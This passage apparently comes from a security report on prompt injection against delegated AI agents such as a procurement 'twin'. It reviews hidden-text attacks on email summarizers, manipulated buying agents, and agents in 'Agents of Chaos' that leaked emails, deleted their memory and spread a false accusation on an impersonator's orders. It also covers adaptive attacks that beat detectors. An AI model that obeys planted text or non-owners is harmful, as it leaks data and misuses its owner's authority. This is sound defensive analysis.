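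*An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* reports an attack on email summaries that Gibney tested for the security company Forcepoint. He connected Claude Haiku 4.5 to an Outlook mailbox with a simple instruction to summarise emails and no protection against injection. In an email about an invoice, he hid a passage that described the visible text as an outdated draft and gave a different amount and date. All ten summaries of the altered email gave the false amount, which was over five times the real one, and none mentioned a contradiction. None of the ten summaries of the unaltered email contained the false details.

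The ten-out-of-ten result is weaker than it sounds because Gibney turned off the randomness in the model's output, so the ten runs amount to little more than one. The hidden passage also combined false data with orders, and the test doesn't separate their effects.

People may believe a false claim more readily when an assistant repeats it. *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface* (Underhill, 2026) describes how researchers at the security company Permiso used planted text to alter Microsoft Copilot's email summaries. One of them thought the most interesting result was how much more convincing the text became when it appeared in Copilot's own window. That is an unmeasured impression, but the concern applies at least as much to a twin, whose summary arrives in a colleague's voice.

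### Buying agents in a simulated market

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) compared persuasion with injection directly. The researchers built a simulated market at Microsoft in which AI agents bought restaurant meals or contractors' services for customers, and other agents represented the sellers. They added manipulative text to some sellers' descriptions and counted the payments those sellers received. The mildest versions cited fake awards or fake customer reviews. Others made alarming claims about competitors or imitated system instructions.

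These attacks had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. With GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, manipulative sellers typically received less than one of three possible payments, although Gemini 2.5 Flash was somewhat vulnerable to the strongest injection. GPT-4o, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-4B did much worse. Injection often led them to send every payment to the manipulative seller, and false claims about awards and reviews also won that seller extra payments, especially with the two smaller models.

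The agents also had a bias that an attacker can exploit without manipulative text. They accepted the first offer 60–100% of the time and hardly ever took the third. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most resistant to manipulative descriptions, took the first offer every time in some tests. If the procurement twin behaved like this, a supplier could gain more from replying first than from writing a clever lie. The models in the study are at least a year old, so both results need to be checked on current models.

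### Where persuasion ends and injection begins

Every supplier wants to influence the twin, and a sensible definition of injection has to let a supplier praise its own boxes.

The presence of a command is a poor test for manipulation. In one case before Brazil's Supreme Court, hidden text asked AI tools to grant an appeal, which is what anyone who files an appeal asks for openly. Estado de Minas reports that court documents contain so many legitimate orders that the makers of DEFlagra, a Brazilian detector, had to design it to tell a summons from an order to a machine. Supplier B's note contains no command but still changes the result.

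Concealment is a better test where it applies, because it is hard to think of an honest reason to show a machine an argument while hiding it from the person who relies on that machine. Li and colleagues note that the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference treats hidden instructions to language models as research misconduct. But the test does not apply to B, because B hid nothing.

Falsehood covers B's note and a fake certificate, either of which might also fool a human buyer, but not honest text that a seller has tuned to rank well with a machine. *CHASE* (2026) simulated writers who kept revising documents to rank higher with one fixed model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Over repeated rounds, the features that earned a high rank became a worse guide to quality, as judged by a different model. Such tuning is close to ordinary search-engine marketing, and calling it an attack would make the term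 too broad to be of much use.

The most useful question for a twin is probably who has authority over the part of the decision that the text affects. A supplier can give evidence about its own prices and boxes, which the twin may believe or check, but only the manager or her employer can set criteria, weights and thresholds. On this view, B's note is an injection even though it reads like a thank-you, because it works only if the twin lets an outsider set the manager's priorities. A fake certificate would count as fraud rather than injection, and a boast as advertising. The test is harder to apply inside the company, where a finance director who writes that cost matters more this year may be entitled to change the weights or may only be giving an opinion.

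The statistics also depend on the definition of prompt injection. Zhang and colleagues include hidden skills and find prompt injection in about 1% of résumés. Kevin Kim, an employment lawyer at the US firm Mintz, distinguishes instructions to a system from false information given to it, and calls only the instructions prompt injection. By his definition, the same data contain roughly 140 cases, or 0.07%.

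A defence that looks only for commands does badly on such data. Zhang and colleagues tried three general-purpose detectors on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden text. PromptGuard found 5% of the 100 and PromptArmor 7%. DataSentinel found 87%, but only by flagging nearly every résumé. The researchers' own two detectors look for text that software can extract but a person can't see, so they can catch a hidden list of skills as well as a hidden order. The comparison favoured these two, because both had already flagged all 100 of the résumés counted as containing hidden text. Neither detector is designed to catch B's note, which anyone could read.

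Keeping the manager's weights and thresholds on the same login-protected settings page as her other rules would help protect against that note. The twin could also check a certificate with the body that issued it. Neither measure would correct a preference for flattering descriptions or for the first reply. Such a preference might become visible only when someone compares many of the twin's decisions.

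## What delegated authority adds to the harm

A slanted recommendation does damage only when someone acts on it. The procurement twin can act on its own recommendations because it has delegated authority, the permissions and standing to act on the manager's behalf. A supplier that can't approve its own invoice can therefore try to get the twin to approve it.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when someone induces it to use its legitimate permissions on their behalf. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the engineers had given it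 permission to write there. The same directory held the billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

The code was correct when the engineers wrote it. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the customer who ran it and the company that installed it. The compiler had no way to specify which one it was relying on when it opened a file. His remedy was a "capability", a digital key that identifies a file and permits its use. The customer supplies a key for the output file and the compiler uses it to write the output, so a customer without a key to the billing file can't direct the output there.

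The procurement twin also combines two sources of authority. A supplier's email starts the work, and the manager's token lets the twin approve the payment. Hardy's remedy relies on a programmer to decide in advance which key to use for each job, but in a twin, the model chooses what to do based on a context that the supplier partly wrote.

David C made a similar argument for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In SQL injection, a database treats text typed into a web form as a command. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the text separately. A language model has no equivalent separation, so he calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but with a language model they can only make the confusion rarer or less harmful.

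A model may almost never obey planted text, and the best models of 2026 are fairly close to that on published tests. But if nobody can guarantee that it never will, the damage from a single success matters a great deal. David C advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use. For the procurement twin, that means treating each supplier who emails it as someone who could read the manager's mail and approve invoices up to $10,000. An organisation that can't tolerate the remaining risk may have to do the job without a language model.

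He also recommends that while a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. The rule came out of an online discussion between the software developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Applied strictly, it would take away the twin's power to approve an invoice as soon as the twin opened one. The rule is sound, but it conflicts with the reason for buying this twin.

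### Two tests for dangerous combinations

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. Checking for this combination helps identify systems in which a successful injection would do serious harm. An attacker can plant an instruction in the untrusted content that makes the agent collect the private data and send it to them. Even loading an image or offering the user a link can send data out, as EchoLeak showed.

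Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) starts from a hypothetical email assistant that reads an inbox and sends replies. It recommends that, until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in one session. This rule covers a wider range of harm than Willison's. The table matches the three properties with his.

| Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | In the procurement twin |
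| --- | --- | --- |
| Exposure to untrusted content | Processes untrustworthy inputs | Suppliers' emails and invoices |
| Access to private data | Access to sensitive systems or private data | The manager's mail, the supply contracts and the accounting system |
| Ability to communicate externally | Changes state or communicates externally | Approves payments and replies to suppliers |

The twin fails both tests. Willison's test covers the risk that a supplier's email could make the twin send out a rival's prices. Meta's test also covers a fraudulent approval, which changes a record in the accounting system but may not reveal any information.

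Removing any one property would make the twin much less useful. Without suppliers' text, it has no invoices to process. Without the accounting system, it can't compare an invoice with the purchase order. Without the power to approve or reply, it can only prepare drafts for the manager. According to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*, an agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions.

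Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a diagram that labels every pair of properties "Safe", but a twin that passes the test can still be unsafe. If the procurement twin could only advise, it would have just the first two properties. Supplier B's false note about the manager's priorities could still change the twin's recommendation, and the manager might then sign the contract herself.

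A twin's memory also makes the phrase "in one session" harder to apply. A session in which the twin reads only its own notes appears to contain no untrustworthy input, but an outsider's email may have shaped one of those notes weeks earlier. The test works for a twin only if text from outsiders still counts as untrustworthy after the twin has rewritten and saved it.

### Permission, power and trust

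"Authority" can mean three different things for a twin, and a control on one of them may do nothing about the others.

Technical permission is what the software allows. If the manager's token can approve a $50,000 invoice in the accounting system, the twin has technical permission to approve it, whatever her employer intended.

Formal power is what the organisation has authorised the twin to decide. The manager's employer authorised it to approve invoices of up to $10,000 each. The twin's credentials may let it do more, since, as OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns, a valid credential may open a system without establishing which actions are authorised. If the accounting system enforces the limit, the twin can't exceed its authority on any one invoice. But the limit doesn't cap the total, so a supplier with enough matching purchase orders could get several false invoices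 approved.

Trust here means what other people will do because a request seems to come from the owner. No administrator grants it, and it has no fixed maximum. If the twin tells a colleague in accounts that the manager has cleared a $48,000 payment and needs it sent today, the colleague may make the payment using his own permission. The accounting system would record that an authorised person approved a payment within his limit.

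Gelfand and colleagues illustrate the difference with a scenario in which a finance chief has left the company. An invoice bot still running under the chief's limit can approve invoices under $10,000. The chief's twin can persuade the controller to approve a $500,000 "emergency" payment by drawing on the two colleagues' history and the way the chief phrased urgent requests. The limit applies only to payments the bot makes itself, so it doesn't stop the twin from messaging the controller, who becomes the deputy in Hardy's terms.

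This scenario is hypothetical, and a controller would normally know that the finance chief had left. The trick seems more likely to work while the chief is on holiday, or on a bank or supplier that doesn't know about the departure. But people can trust a twin without the trust layer, which Gelfand and colleagues rated as theoretical. The fraudsters who deceived Arup's employee needed only convincing faces and voices.

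### Agents that obeyed people who were not their owners

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of obedience with real people. The study set up AI agents on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal assistants. Each agent had an owner, a memory that lasted between sessions, a working email account, access to the chat service Discord and its own virtual computer. Four of the named agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make them misbehave. The agents held delegated authority but were not twins, because they had their own names and did not imitate their owners.

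The agents carried out most requests from people who were not their owners, as long as the request didn't look harmful. One researcher told an agent called Ash that he urgently needed some lost emails, and asked for a list in a particular file format. Ash sent him details of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and later the full text of nine unrelated ones. Another agent, Jarvis, managed its owner's mailbox. It refused a direct request for the social security number in an email, but when the researcher asked for the email itself, Jarvis sent it with the social security number, bank account and medical details included.

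A researcher also impersonated Ash's owner by copying his display name. Ash refused in the channel it and the researcher had been using, because it noticed that the account number was still the researcher's. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of that exchange and accepted the name. Ash followed the researcher's orders to delete the files that held its memory and configuration, and it let the researcher reassign administrative access.

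Another researcher gained lasting control without impersonating anyone. He persuaded Ash to write a "constitution" with him for running the Discord server, and Ash saved a link to the document in its memory. He could still edit the document, so he added special days with their own rules and a list of banned members. Ash then removed people from the server and tried to get other agents to shut down. It also sent the link to another agent without being asked. A twin would have the same weakness if its approval rules were kept in a document that an outsider could edit.

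Ash also showed how an agent's standing can do harm. After the two weeks, a researcher posing as the owner told Ash that a man with an invented name was planning violence and that it should warn everyone. Ash had permission to send email, and no spending limit applied. It sent the accusation to its full mailing list, and several recipients asked about it within minutes.

The agents resisted many cruder attacks. One refused instructions hidden in encoded text and in an image, and rejected more than 14 variations on fake system tags. Another refused to forge an email's sender. The agents were much better at recognising familiar attacks and openly harmful requests than an ordinary request from the wrong person. Shapira and colleagues suggest that such agents have no reliable representation of whom they serve, and tend to satisfy whoever speaks most urgently, recently or forcefully.

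The study shows that these failures can happen but not how often, because the researchers didn't try to estimate rates and left some failed attempts out of the paper. They also gave the agents unrestricted access to their virtual computers and let them rewrite their own instructions, which a careful employer would not do. Tighter permissions would have prevented some of the damage, but they would have done less to prevent the email disclosures, since an assistant that manages a mailbox has to be able to read it.

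### How small chances add up

A twin reads new text every day, so even a very low success rate per attack can produce a high risk over a year. Let *p* be the chance that one hostile item succeeds and *n* the number of hostile items. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.1% and one hostile item a day, this gives 1 − 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 31% in a year.

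| Success rate per item | One hostile item a week | One a day | Ten a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 4% | 31% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 31% | 97% |
| 1% | 41% | 97% | Almost 100% |

The twin's authority determines how much each successful attack costs. If the twin receives one malicious item a day and 0.1% of them succeed, the expected number of successes is 365 × 0.001, or 0.365 a year. If each success costs the manager's full $10,000 limit, the expected loss is $3,650 a year. If each one instead leads a colleague to release $500,000, the expected loss is $182,500 a year, even though the model and the rate of attack are the same.

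Attempts are independent if the result of one gives no information about the next. That would be roughly true of unrelated attacks from strangers, but not of the same attack sent repeatedly, because whatever stopped the first copy will probably stop the rest. The formula can therefore overstate the risk from simple repetition, as it would for the 200 attempts on Claude Opus 4.6.

The formula can badly understate the risk from an adaptive attack because it treats the chance of success, *p*, as fixed. In *Agents of Chaos*, several researchers tried to impersonate Ash's owner and failed before one of them succeeded by opening a new channel. A colleague later used the same method successfully to spread the false accusation. The chance of success was low until someone found the gap, then stayed high until someone closed it. Willison likewise calls 99% a failing grade in application security because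 an adversary will look for the remaining 1%.

If a company runs 500 twins on one model with similar settings, an attack that works on one may work on most of the others within hours.

Rates this low are hard to rule out by testing. In August 2026, Willison discussed a test that Anthropic had commissioned of Claude Code, its programming agent, in a mode that automatically screens the agent's actions. None of 720 injection attempts succeeded. He said he would love to believe the problem was solved but wanted more independent confirmation. Even if the 720 attempts had been independent, the result would be compatible with a true success rate of about 0.4%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, one hostile item a day would have about a 77% chance of succeeding at least once within a year. The attempts covered only 72 scenarios, so they provide weaker evidence than 720 independent attempts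 would.

### Who has to honour what a manipulated twin agrees to

Suppose planted text leads the procurement twin to accept a $90,000 packaging contract by email. The manager's employer wants to refuse to honor it because the twin's limit was $10,000.

If the supplier planted the text, the employer has a strong case, because people generally can't enforce a bargain they obtained by fraud. The case is harder if the supplier is innocent, for example if a broker who earns commission on the sale planted the text and the supplier only received an acceptance in the manager's name.

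Under the common-law doctrine of apparent authority, a company may have to honour an agreement that its representative had no power to make. The other party must have reasonably believed that the representative had that power, and the belief must come from something the company did. Introducing the twin to suppliers as the manager's stand-in could be enough. A limit written in the twin's persona text wouldn't protect the company, because the supplier never saw it. A clear notice in every email that the twin can't accept contracts above $10,000 would probably protect the company.

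Apparent authority can also outlast a job. If a company doesn't tell its suppliers that the finance chief has left, they may still be entitled to rely on messages that appear to come from the chief's office, so a twin left running after its owner leaves is a legal problem as well as a security problem. The company's position would be even weaker in TrendAI's scenario, because the controller who approves the $500,000 has actual authority to do so.

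The doctrine doesn't fit software neatly. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, says a computer program can't legally be an agent. A court could instead treat the twin as the company's tool and its messages as the company's own.

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal took a similar approach in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot wrongly told him he could claim the discount after travelling, and the airline refused to pay. The tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected this, held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

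The decision is often cited, but it carries limited weight for twins. It came from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts. It concerned wrong information rather than a contract, and nobody had manipulated the chatbot. Moffatt won because he had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer, which a person who planted the answer could not claim.

Under the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, software acting as an electronic agent can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what it did. The employer therefore couldn't escape the packaging contract merely by showing that the manager never read it. The act has a special rule for a person who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, but none for a company whose own agent has been deceived. A court would have to apply general law on mistake and fraud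 instead.

The United Nations' 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting addresses the problem more directly. Its rule on unexpected actions prevents the other party from relying on what an automated system did if the operator could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that. A supplier who planted the text would therefore be unable to rely on the system's action, while an innocent supplier still could. But a model law has force only where a country enacts it, and even there a court might decide that the operator should have expected prompt injection because it is now so well known.

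It is also unsettled who bears the loss once the company has paid. The company could try to recover the money from the attacker, if it can find them, or from the twin's vendor, whose contract may exclude such claims. Shapira and colleagues note that legal scholars have proposed holding developers liable for defective design, or making them give up profits they earned unjustly at others' expense. The manager would not normally owe the supplier anything, since she was buying for her employer, but her employer might blame her for the rules she gave the twin. Gelfand and colleagues expect the company to be liable if the twin is company property. They consider the answer unclear if employees come to own their twins and take them from job to job.

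## Detecting planted instructions in what the twin reads

A planted instruction can't make the model that acts for the manager misuse her authority if it never reaches that model. Many companies therefore put a detector between an agent's tools and its context. The detector scores each email, file or tool result, and if the score passes a threshold, the software blocks the item or sends it for a slower check. A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises the false positive rate, the share of harmless items that the detector flags. A detection rate therefore means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

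Some detectors examine only the text or the file that holds it. Others run a model on the text and measure how the text affects the model.

### Comparing what a person sees with what the model reads

A detector can find hidden text by drawing the page as an image, reading the words in the image, and comparing them with the words that software extracts from the file. Words that appear only in the extracted text are suspect. *PhantomLint* (2025) argues that such a detector should not depend on any one hiding method, because there are many. In a PDF, for example, the text can be on a layer that is switched off, or in a font that shows different letters from the ones stored.

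A detector has to examine a document before software extracts its text, because extraction discards the colours, positions and fonts that would show that someone hid an instruction. Most filters run only after this step. For *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) generated 29,322 one-page PDFs, a third of them with hidden instructions. Their detector, which combined layout features with the extracted words, correctly classified 95.9% of a test set of 973 injected files and 973 harmless counterparts. Meta's PromptGuard, a widely used text classifier, found few of the attacks when it received only the extracted text. Layout features alone also did poorly. All the files were generated for the study, and the researchers don't claim that the detector would reliably recognise unfamiliar kinds of attack.

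Hidden text is often harmless. A scanned contract may have an invisible text layer so that people can search it, and web pages carry descriptions for blind users. The comparison also misses any attack in plain sight, such as the EchoLeak email or a calendar invitation's title.

### Trained classifiers

A classifier is a model that developers train on labelled examples of harmless and hostile text. It outputs the probability that a given item of text contains an injection. Most classifiers have fewer than a billion parameters, so screening everything an agent reads takes little compute.

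Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared 15 classifiers on three benchmarks. Two of them, AgentDojo and τ-bench, came from simulated agents. τ-bench imitates customer service at a shop and an airline. Liu replayed their correct tool calls without a model to get results known to be harmless, then inserted attacks and repeated the calls. The third benchmark, BIPIA, plants instructions in emails, tables and answers about code. The first three columns of figures show the share of each benchmark's attacks caught when the threshold let the classifier flag 1% of that benchmark's harmless items. The last column shows the share of harmless AgentDojo tasks in which the classifier would have flagged something at its default threshold.

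| Classifier | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught | Harmless tasks affected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100% | 37.7% | 0% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% | 3.1% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 17.5% |
| PromptGuard 2 (larger version) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 2.1% |
| PromptGuard 1 | 9.5% | 2.9% | 36.0% | 53.6% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 59.8% |

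PIGuard had the best result on BIPIA and one of the worst on AgentDojo. Its published training data includes 1,116 BIPIA examples, which explains the difference. The test attacks were not among these examples, but they came from the same generator and appeared in the same kinds of document. The training data also included, as short prompts, most of the attack instructions that Liu used in τ-bench, but this did not help PIGuard detect them. It caught 52.1% of the items with attacks from its training data and 55.8% of the items with other attacks.

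A classifier seems to work on items that resemble its training examples in form, so a high benchmark score may show only that the benchmark resembles those examples. Horizon-Labs, which led both agent tests, had trained on tool results with planted instructions, though its training data did not overlap with the benchmarks. A company choosing a detector for the procurement twin would learn more from running the candidates on a few thousand of the manager's own emails and invoices than from comparing benchmark scores.

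Detectors sometimes flag plainly harmless text with high confidence. PIGuard, for example, gave its maximum score to a tool result that only confirmed a password change. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) found that raising the threshold can't fix such errors in detectors trained specifically on injections. About a third of the harmless texts these detectors wrongly flagged had received injection probabilities above 0.9, so a threshold high enough to spare them would also let many attacks through.

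### A second model as judge

A company can ask a general language model whether each item contains text meant to redirect an agent, instead of training a classifier. The output is a yes or no, or the probability of a yes. This method needs no training data, and the model can be given the user's request as context. However, it costs more per item than a trained classifier, and the hostile text could redirect the model that checks it.

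*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well current models judge whether a web page contains an injection. Most of the injections came from live websites that a browser agent visited between September 2025 and September 2026. Each attacked page had a copy without the injection. The researchers also used such pairs to train a small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, to score the attacked page higher than its copy, so it could not succeed just by learning which topics or layouts attackers prefer.

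The table gives results for pages in their original HTML. The detection rates are calculated from the accuracy and false positive rates that the study reports, given that half the test pages contained attacks.

| Detector | Attacked pages caught | Clean pages flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | about 98% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 97% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | about 98% | 21.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 99% | 25.3% |
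| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 80% | 4.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 98% | 66.9% |

BrowseSafe-Guard cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $18.95 to $180.61 for the frontier models. But it was trained on other pages from the same collection, so Liu's warning also applies to it. When the software converted the pages to Markdown, a simpler text format, BrowseSafe-Guard flagged 7.4% of the clean pages.

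Chen and colleagues gave 15 of the models they had tested as judges the same attacked pages again, this time with a user's task to complete. In 74% of the cases where a model followed the injection, that model had flagged the page when asked only to classify it. A separate check could therefore help a twin even if it used the same model as the twin.

Small models do worse as judges. Liu gave two models with 7–8 billion parameters the user's request along with each tool result, and they caught 54–78% of the attacks on simulated agents at a 1% false positive rate. On BIPIA, one of them caught only 1% of the attacks that change how a model answers the user's own question. Attacks on a twin's recommendations would be of this kind. Liu asked the models about unwanted actions, so they might catch more of these attacks with a differently worded prompt.

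### Measuring how the text affects a model

A known-answer test gives a model a simple task and checks whether the suspect text disrupts it. *DataSentinel* (2025) generates a random string, the key *k*, and writes an instruction *s* to repeat the key and ignore whatever follows. It then adds the suspect item *x* and runs a detection model *g* on the result. The rule is:

flag *x* if *k* does not appear in *g*(*s* followed by *x*)

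DataSentinel tests a text by asking a detection model to repeat a key while processing that text. An injected command should distract the model from repeating the key, and the developers fine-tuned the model to be easily distracted. But a planted text can still change how the twin does its job without stopping the detection model from repeating the key. In November 2026, He and colleagues reported that DataSentinel cut the average success rate of five fixed attacks on a Qwen3-4B agent only from 33.3% to 23.4%. It flagged nearly all the résumés described earlier.

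Probes of a model's internal activations, like those used to study role confusion, can also detect planted instructions. TaskTracker, the method in *Get my drift?* (2024), records the activations after the model has read the user's request and again after it has read the outside text. It subtracts the first set from the second, and a simple classifier decides whether the difference looks like a change of task. Probes add little computation because the model produces the activations anyway. But they need access to those activations, so a vendor that rents a proprietary model can't add its own probes.

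Tests can overstate how well probes detect injections. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) built a baseline detector from seven numbers describing the position in the conversation and the length of the text, without using any data from the model. In a standard test, it scored an attacked moment above a harmless one 96–98% of the time, because the benchmark's attacks appear at predictable points and make tool results longer.

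They then tested ordinary probes on harmless text placed at the same points in the same conversations, and tried adding such cases to the training data. The table shows medians over six open models, for applications the probes were trained on.

| Harmless text | Flagged by ordinary probes | Flagged after the extra training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same conversation without the injection | 80% | 17% |
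| A harmless notice formatted like an attack | 98% | 11% |
| An instruction meant for a human reader | 90% | 33% |

The last row matters most for a twin, since office mail is full of harmless requests, such as to bring a laptop to a meeting. In applications outside their training data, the improved probes flagged only 15% of these instructions but caught just 58% of attacks written as plain text.

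*MELON* (2025) instead checks whether planted instructions affect the agent's actions. It runs the agent normally and records its tool calls, then runs the model again on the same tool results with a neutral request, such as to summarise them, in place of the user's. If the same action appears again, the tool results probably caused it, and MELON raises an alarm. In tests by He and colleagues, this reduced the average attack success rate from 33.3% to 3.9%. However, the second run requires a lot of extra computing, and MELON can mistake an action that properly depends on the tool results for an attack. For example, if a colleague emails to ask for last year's contract, the twin might send it in both runs and trigger a false alarm.

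### When almost everything is harmless

Suppose the procurement twin reads 10,000 items, 5 of them hostile, and a detector catches 95% of hostile items and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

- Real alarms: 5 × 0.95 = 4.75
- False alarms: 9,995 × 0.01 = 99.95

That makes about 105 alarms, of which about 5 are real. More generally, if a share *h* of the items is hostile, the detection rate is *d* and the false positive rate is *f*, then the share of alarms that are real is

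*hd* / (*hd* + (1 − *h*)*f*)

Here, about 4.5% of alarms are real. Raising the detection rate to 100% would barely change that share. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would leave about 10 false alarms, so about a third of all alarms would be real. GPT-6 Astra's false positive rate of 14.3% on web pages would produce about 1,400 false alarms.

In real use, most of the alarms raised by the browser agent behind BrowseSafe++ appear to have been false. Its classifier flagged about 603,000 pages in just over a year. Chen and colleagues added a sample of pages that matched certain keywords, removed duplicates, and had three models vote on the remaining 1.09 million. Only 58,036, or 5.3%, received enough votes to count as injections. Even if the classifier had flagged all of these, only about a tenth of its alarms would have been real. This estimate depends on the models' votes, which may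 be wrong.

A common remedy is to run a detector that needs little compute on every item and send only what it flags to a judge that needs more. In the example, the judge would read 105 items instead of 10,000. If it also caught 95% of attacks and wrongly flagged 15% of harmless items, about 15 false alarms and 4 or 5 real attacks would reach the manager. This assumes that the two detectors' mistakes are unrelated. If one wrongly flags an odd but harmless email, the other may well flag it too, so the real number of false alarms would probably be higher.

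### What blocking does to the owner's work

A detector that drops a flagged item also drops the information the twin needed from it. If someone plants a command in a genuine invoice, blocking the invoice protects the manager's money but leaves the supplier unpaid.

He and colleagues measured this on AgentDojo. They tested five fixed attacks, each on 420 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's task, and also ran 97 ordinary tasks without an attack. The table shows the results for a Qwen3-4B agent, with the attack columns averaged over the five attacks.

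| Detector | Attacks that succeeded | User's tasks completed under attack | User's tasks completed without an attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
| DataSentinel | 23.4% | 36.1% | 57.7% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 37.7% | 54.6% |

The most extreme result came from an attack that imitates the format of a chat. PromptGuard cut the attack's success rate from 46.19% to 0.24%, but the agent it protected finished only 16.19% of the user's tasks, compared with 31.90% for the unprotected agent. The same model finished 58.10% after being trained to ignore injections while still using the text around them. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* attributes PromptGuard's low figure to the detector throwing out the whole email or document.

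PIGuard's results seem to contradict Liu's estimate that its false alarms would affect 59.8% of AgentDojo's harmless tasks. Without an attack, the agent protected by PIGuard completed slightly more tasks than the unprotected one. The discrepancy may be partly because Liu counts a task as blocked if PIGuard flags any tool result in it. For example, if the flagged result only confirms that a password has changed, the change has already happened, and AgentDojo's automatic check could still count the task as done. Different settings could also contribute.

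Blocking also gives an attacker a way to keep legitimate documents from the twin. Someone who wants to delay a rival's contract could add an obvious injection to a shared document about it, and the detector would block the document. Holding flagged items for the manager to review would avoid this, but she would also have to review the false alarms. If 21 out of 22 alarms are false, she may start approving flagged items without reading them.

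### Attackers who adapt

The detection rates so far come from attacks that did not adapt to the detector. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection. Some attacks came from automated methods that score each attempt and revise it, and others from a contest with more than 500 participants. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had mostly reported success rates near zero.

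Automated search beat Google's Model Armor, PromptGuard and a detector from the company Protect AI more than 90% of the time. It beat PIGuard 71% of the time. Against MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about how MELON worked, and 95% once the researchers supplied it. With that information, the search produced instructions that took effect only in the normal run. On a subset of the tests, the search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human contestants together succeeded in all of them.

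Many of the successful texts showed no obvious sign of an attack. They presented the attacker's action as a company rule or as a step needed to finish the user's task. Real office mail contains many such rules and steps, so a detector strict enough to catch the attacks would also flag a lot of harmless mail.

The test favoured the attackers. They had plenty of computing power, and in the search against the text classifiers they could see the detector's score after each attempt. A supplier who emails the procurement twin gets no score, though a reply from the twin would show that the message got through. The supplier could also practise on the many detectors that anyone can download. But text that gets past the detector must also persuade the twin's model.

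Researchers who later studied detectors mostly accept the criticism. Liu calls the measured detection rates upper bounds because an adaptive attacker, who keeps revising an attack to beat the detector, would lower them. Kale and Vishwanath leave adaptive attacks out of their study. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, claim better protection from combining a filter on the user's input, a ranking of sources when the software assembles the context, and a check on the output. On 5,080 samples, this combination cut attack success from 71.4% to 11.3%, with a 4.8% false positive rate and a typical delay of 61 milliseconds. Those figures don't show how it would fare against an adaptive attacker.

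There is some evidence that different kinds of detector fail separately. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) describes a string of characters, found using full access to Qwen3-4B, that hid an injection from a probe. At a 5% false positive rate, the string cut the probe's detection rate from 100% to 47.5%. A text classifier's rate fell only from 62.5% to 60.0%, but the string was designed to fool only the probe. Nasr and colleagues also got past several detectors used in combination.

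Newer models are also vulnerable. Chen and colleagues replayed injections from their collection against seven agents, and the injections succeeded in 0.5–4.0% of 1,024 tasks. When an automated attacker could revise each injection, with up to 64 attempts per task, the success rate rose to 30.7% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65.2% against GPT-5.5, and 78.8–95.4% against the other five. Against Sonnet 5, the rate was 40.6% when the goal was to change the agent's answer and 7.9% when the goal was to make it change a record. A twin that only gives advice may therefore be easier to manipulate than its lack of permissions suggests.

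Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks, and most of the planted text that researchers have found on live websites is crude. A detector therefore has some value to a company, but having one is a weak reason to let the twin approve larger payments.

### False facts without an instruction

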